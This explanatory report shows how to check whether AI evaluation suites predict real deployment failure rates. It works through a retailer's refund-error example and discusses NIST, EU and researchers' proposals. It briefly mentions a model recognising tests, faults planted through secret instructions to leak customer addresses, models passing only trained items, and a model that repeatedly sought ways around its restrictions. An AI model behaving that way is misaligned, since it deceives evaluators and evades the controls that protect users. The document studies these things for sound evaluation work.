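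Reviewers can learn more by concentrating on the replies most likely to be failures. The retailer's suite replays 300,000 turns, and the grader flags 177 of them. Staff check these against the simulated payment records and confirm 27 failures. The grader also gives each reply a suspicion score, so staff check a random 1,000 of the 3,000 most suspicious unflagged replies. They find one failure, which suggests about three among the 3,000. The total is therefore about 30 failures in 300,000 turns, or 10 per 100,000, and the grader's sensitivity is about 90%.

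This assumes that nearly all the missed failures are among those 3,000 replies. Customer complaints can test this assumption after release, because people who never receive a refund will complain whatever score the grader gave the reply. If many complaints concern replies that the grader scored as harmless, the estimate is too low.

The International Network acknowledges that outside evaluators often have limited resources, but the 1,177 checks take only about 39 hours at two minutes each. The work depends mainly on how many replies staff read, not on how many the model writes. For much rarer failures, the main burden becomes generating replies, which more efficient labelling can't reduce.

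Fixed answer keys also need checking. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports an experiment with τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. When the researchers used only tasks without known grading errors, almost every agent's confidence predicted its success better, because the errors had made agents look overconfident when they were right.

### Compare the test with real use

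The retailer builds its suite from last month's conversations, so the topics and conversation lengths match recent use. It also checks that the model calls each tool about as often as in real conversations. In 4% of the replays, the new model's reasoning mentions a test. Even if the model never failed in those replays, excluding them would raise the forecast only from 10 to about 10.4. But the model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so the retailer reruns part of the suite in three versions, with the test's purpose stated correctly, stated wrongly and left out.

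Brundage and colleagues also propose that auditors check that the tested system matches the deployed one, including its configuration. A retailer that tests the model with one set of instructions and releases it with another has not tested the version it released.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) goes furthest of the official documents on external validity. It commits its signatories to evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, and defines external validity as calibration good enough for the results to stand in for the model's behaviour outside the test. Developers must also match the expected context of use, for example by testing the model with equivalent tools, and usually have to bring in independent evaluators.

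The code suggests that developers may show external validity by documenting the test environment, how it differs from the real world and how varied it is. A developer could do all of this without comparing a prediction with an outcome. However, the code gives these steps only as examples, and it separately requires monitoring after release, which could supply the outcomes.

The code's reach is also limited. It is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Its safety and security chapter, which contains these commitments, applies only to models that pose systemic risks, such as help with weapons or large cyberattacks, so it does not cover the retailer's false refunds. Lighter tests during development do not have to meet the standard either.

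In the United States, guidance on this subject is voluntary and still in draft. NIST, the federal standards agency, announced the draft, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. According to Princeton University, the draft lists external validity among its principles for designing a test. The consultation closed in March, but the International Network's guide still linked to the draft in July. That guide recommends reflecting the conditions of real use "as far as is practical", but leaves out tests of how models tend to behave, tests of agents and the interpretation of results, which cover most of what a deployment forecast requires.

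A second American draft, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), addresses the problem more directly. It presents a four-stage method for organisations to design their own assessments of a system's real-world effects. Consultation on the draft ended in October 2026. The European code is therefore the only one of these documents that commits developers to external validity, and its commitments do not specify how accurate a forecast must be.

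Outside evaluators usually cannot see the private conversations they need to compare a suite with real use. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few auditors read sensitive material on the company's premises under strict confidentiality, or having an AI system summarise what auditors may not see. An evaluator could also write the comparison program, have the developer run it on the conversations and receive only the totals, but would then have to verify that the developer used the right data.

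In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements to give four outside organisations more access, according to Zvi Mowshowitz. One of them, Transluce, will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations. OpenAI says Transluce will receive the evaluations, their results and supporting data on model behaviour, but does not mention users' conversations. The assessment lasts six weeks, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Mowshowitz considers the agreements useful but well short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Transluce may be able to judge whether the suites cover the right behaviour, but without data on production outcomes it cannot measure how well the suites predict those outcomes.

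### Freeze the forecast and score it later

Before release, the retailer records its forecast of 10 failures per 100,000 turns. This forecast has a margin of error, because 30 failures in 300,000 turns are compatible with a rate anywhere from about 7 to 14. The retailer also records a baseline forecast of 30, which assumes no change from the old model's real rate. It then writes down how many turns it will examine and what result would count against the suite. Brundage and colleagues recommend this kind of pre-registration because it stops evaluators from fitting the criteria to the results.

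The number of turns matters a great deal. A two-day trial at 10,000 turns a day would produce 20,000 turns and, if the forecast is right, about two failures. The chance of four or more would be

$$P(X\ge 4)=1-e^{-2}\left(1+2+\frac{2^2}{2!}+\frac{2^3}{3!}\right)\approx 0.14$$

If the real rate were 10, the trial would produce at least twice the expected number of failures 14% of the time by chance. If it were 20, the trial would still produce fewer than four failures 43% of the time. The retailer needs about 170,000 turns to tell a rate of 10 from one of 20 with less than a 5% chance of error either way, and more than 500,000 to tell 10 from the team's limit of 15.

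It therefore waits for 700,000 turns, which takes 70 days, and keeps the full team in the meantime. If the forecast is right, about 70 failures will occur. Staff repeat the grading procedure, this time against real payment records. They confirm 126 failures among the flagged replies and another 4 in a sample of suspicious ones, so they estimate 140 in all.

A true rate of 10 per 100,000 would produce 140 or more failures less than once in a trillion such periods, so the result refutes the forecast. The suite's margin of error does not explain the difference, since even a rate of 14 would produce only about 98 failures. The real rate is about 20, with a 95% range of roughly 17 to 24, which is above the team's limit.

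These calculations treat failures as independent. If they came in bursts of five within a conversation, the 140 failures would represent only 28 separate events. That would still rule out a rate of 10, but the range would widen to between 13 and 29, and the retailer could no longer be sure that the rate exceeded 15. The retailer should count affected conversations as well as turns. Suppose it does, and finds that nearly every failure came from a different conversation.

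The suite's forecast was also less accurate than the baseline, which assumed no change. The suite's forecast was too low by a factor of 2, while the baseline was too high by a factor of 1.5.

Chan's "prediction evaluations" would test, before release, how well a developer can forecast its model's performance. In one version, a regulator takes the developer's initial results and builds a wider set of tests of the same kind. The regulator describes these tests to the developer, prevents it from running them and asks it to predict whether the model will succeed at each. A developer that is right about half the time does not understand how its results generalise. The regulator could then require more testing or closer monitoring. To set a fair standard, Chan suggests comparing the developer's predictions with those of a control group that knows only basic facts about the model, such as its size.

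Chan raises two doubts about the idea. A developer could run the wider tests without predicting anything, and some developers may predict no better than others, in which case testing each developer's predictions would reveal little. But running more tests cannot replace a forecast of deployment, because nobody can run next month's conversations in advance. The second doubt cannot be settled until more than one developer publishes forecasts.

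Underestimating a danger usually does more harm than overestimating it, so a regulator might want to penalise underestimates more heavily. Chan warns that this would encourage developers to exaggerate the danger. A regulator could avoid this by scoring forecasts with a proper scoring rule, which rewards honest forecasts, and building the caution into the release limit. For example, the retailer could shrink its team only if the forecast is below 8, even though the smaller team could handle 15.

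A forecast can also change the release it describes. Suppose the retailer had responded to the forecast by making the model check the payment record before mentioning a refund, and the rate had fallen to 2. The forecast of 10 would look wrong, although it might have been right for the model without the check. A developer should therefore freeze a separate forecast for each configuration it might release, and score only the forecast for the configuration it does release.

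Choosing between models also creates a bias. Suppose four candidates each fail an average of 10 times per 100,000 turns, and a developer tests each on 100,000 turns and releases the one with the fewest failures. On average, the winner will by chance have failed only about 7 times in its test, so its forecast will be too low. Testing the winner again on new conversations removes the bias.

### Plant faults and keep part of the suite secret

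The retailer cannot tell from its count of false refunds whether its suite would detect a different and more serious fault. It can test this by planting faults and seeing how many the suite detects. It cannot retrain a model that it rents from a developer, but it can plant faults by giving copies of the model secret instructions, such as one to disclose other customers' addresses when a user claims to be a courier.

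Suppose the suite detects 12 of 20 such faults and raises no false alarms on 10 clean copies. If one new model in ten has a serious fault, a clean result lowers the chance of a serious fault from 10% to about 4%. With only 20 planted faults, the true sensitivity could be from 36% to 81%. Natural faults may also be harder to find than planted ones, in which case 4% is too low.

Training on the suite can spoil this measurement, because the model may learn only to pass those items. A developer should keep some items out of training and compare the model's failure rates on the two groups. If it fails 0.5% of the items used in training and 2% of held-out items of the same kind, only the 2% figure is a reasonable guide to its behaviour.

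This works only if the secret items stay secret. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on auditors' test material without consent. They also suggest adding canary data, distinctive material that would reveal whether a model had trained on the items. Canary data can't reveal training on similar scenarios that the developer wrote itself. The European Commission's code has a narrower rule that bars signatories from storing or analysing outside evaluators' test runs without permission.

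Governments can also hold the test data themselves. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST has launched a programme that uses data models have not seen, starting with models that handle both images and text. Keeping the data secret prevents models from memorising answers, but it does not make the tasks resemble real use.

### Trace failures back to the suite

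When a failure occurs after release, an evaluator can look for items in the suite with the same conditions and check how the model did on them. If the model failed those too, the suite detected the problem and somebody overlooked or accepted the result. If it passed, either it behaved differently in the test or the grader made a mistake. If no such item exists, the suite has a gap. European insurers do something similar each year when they trace profits and losses to the risks in their models.

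The retailer traces the 130 failures its staff confirmed and finds that 60 followed a time-out in the payment system. The simulated payment system never timed out. The retailer's realism check missed this difference because it compared how often the model called each tool, but not how often the tools failed. Without those 60 failures, the real rate would have been about 11 per 100,000, close to the forecast.

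This explanation is plausible, but the retailer came up with it after seeing the outcome. To test it, the retailer should add time-outs to the simulation, freeze a new forecast and score it on later conversations. If the new forecast is also too low by half, the time-outs were not the main cause.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on three workshops and 87 papers, supports the reasoning behind this step. According to the report, pre-release evaluations mostly take place in controlled settings that cannot capture the dynamics of real use, and findings from monitoring can improve later tests. But Rao and colleagues also found that validated monitoring methods are only beginning to emerge, and that organisations share little information about incidents. Even a developer that traces its own failures well may therefore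 learn nothing from a competitor's.

Princeton University's comment suggests a possible solution from aviation, where staff report incidents anonymously to a shared system. It recommends recording each AI incident in a structured form, along with the kind of unreliability that caused it. Such a system would help only if developers reported failures that their suites had missed, and few developers have an incentive to publicise these. Outside investigators could find some of them. For instance, METR's agreement with OpenAI covers misbehaviour that the company's tests and monitors may have missed during its largest reinforcement learning run.

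### Decide when the result expires

A successful validation applies to one model, configuration and group of users. Brundage and colleagues propose "live certification", in which auditors record these conditions and review or downgrade their conclusion when one changes materially. Slow-changing matters, such as a company's governance, might need only an annual review. A new release or serious incident would trigger an immediate review, and software would continuously monitor changes in configuration and use.

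The European code already contains some triggers. Signatories reassess their safety frameworks at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reason to think a framework is no longer adequate, for example after a serious incident or a material change in a model's capabilities or tendencies. They also run lighter tests during development at points they choose, based for instance on training compute or the number of people with access.

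Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has agreed on what counts as a material change in AI. The tolerable error from the first step can supply a definition. Suppose that a suite has a validated rate of 10 failures per 100,000 turns and a limit of 15, and that the retailer opens the service to business customers, whose conversations fail at a rate of 50. If they account for a share $s$ of all turns, the overall rate reaches the limit when

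$$10(1-s)+50s=15 \quad\Rightarrow\quad s=12.5\%$$

The retailer should therefore revalidate well before one turn in eight comes from business customers. It won't know their failure rate in advance, but it can use a pessimistic guess until it has data. The same calculation works for a new tool or language. A new model generation calls for a full revalidation, because it can change the failure rate for every kind of conversation at once.

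### Three verdicts on one suite

The retailer can now judge the suite for each decision. To judge the suite's rankings, it needs more than the latest comparison, because a coin flip would pick the better of two models half the time. Suppose the retailer has also used the suite for ten earlier updates. The suite picked the better version nine times, while always choosing the newer version would have been right six times.

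| Decision | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between two models | Right in 9 of 10 earlier comparisons, against 6 for the baseline, and right again this time | Fit, while use stays similar |
| Shrink the team | Forecast 10, actual rate about 20, limit 15; less accurate than "no change" | Unfit |
| Open the database | No disclosures in 300,000 replayed turns; detected 12 of 20 planted faults | Unfit |

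The suite ranks the models correctly although both of its rates are wrong. It predicted 16 failures per 100,000 turns for the old model, whose real rate was 30, and 10 for the new one, whose real rate was 20. It underestimated both by about half, so their order was still correct. Getting at least nine of ten comparisons right is good evidence that the suite can rank models, because guessing would do so only about 1% of the time. But this evidence does not cover comparisons with a very different model. If the new model handled time-outs much worse than the old one, the suite would not show it.

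The retailer could also combine the suite with its records. Multiplying the old model's real rate by the proportional change the suite predicted gives $30\times 10/16$, or about 19, which is close to the actual 20 and above the team's limit. If the retailer had recorded this forecast before the release, it would have known not to plan for a smaller team. But it calculated the figure only after seeing the outcome, so it should test the combined forecast on the next release before relying on it.

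The database decision fails for a different reason. By the rule of three, no disclosures in 300,000 turns is compatible with a rate as high as one in 100,000, or one every ten days at the retailer's volume. Another 700,000 clean turns after release, taken alone, would lower that limit only to one every 23 days. More data of this kind will not help in time, because the retailer wants to prevent even the first disclosure.

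Barnett and Thiergart see the same problem with catastrophic risks from AI in general. A record of accurate forecasts would justify some confidence, but they point out that none exists and that there may be few generations of models before one is dangerous. They conclude that developers should still run evaluations, but should not use them to argue that a system is safe unless they can also justify the assumptions. They want regulators to halt development of high-risk systems when the developer cannot justify those assumptions.

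Barnett and Thiergart also say that nobody can currently justify several of these assumptions for systems that might cause harm autonomously. Their rule could therefore stop work on many advanced models, including some that would have turned out to be safe. Whether the rule is still worth adopting depends largely on how likely a catastrophe is, which the evaluations cannot determine.

A simpler option for the retailer is to keep the database closed and give the model a tool that returns only the logged-in customer's record. Engineers can then test the access control directly, and the decision no longer depends on predicting the model's behaviour. A developer of more capable models can also limit access, but this gives it less assurance. OpenAI's long-running model repeatedly looked for ways around its restrictions, so the developer would also have to show that the model cannot bypass the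 access control.
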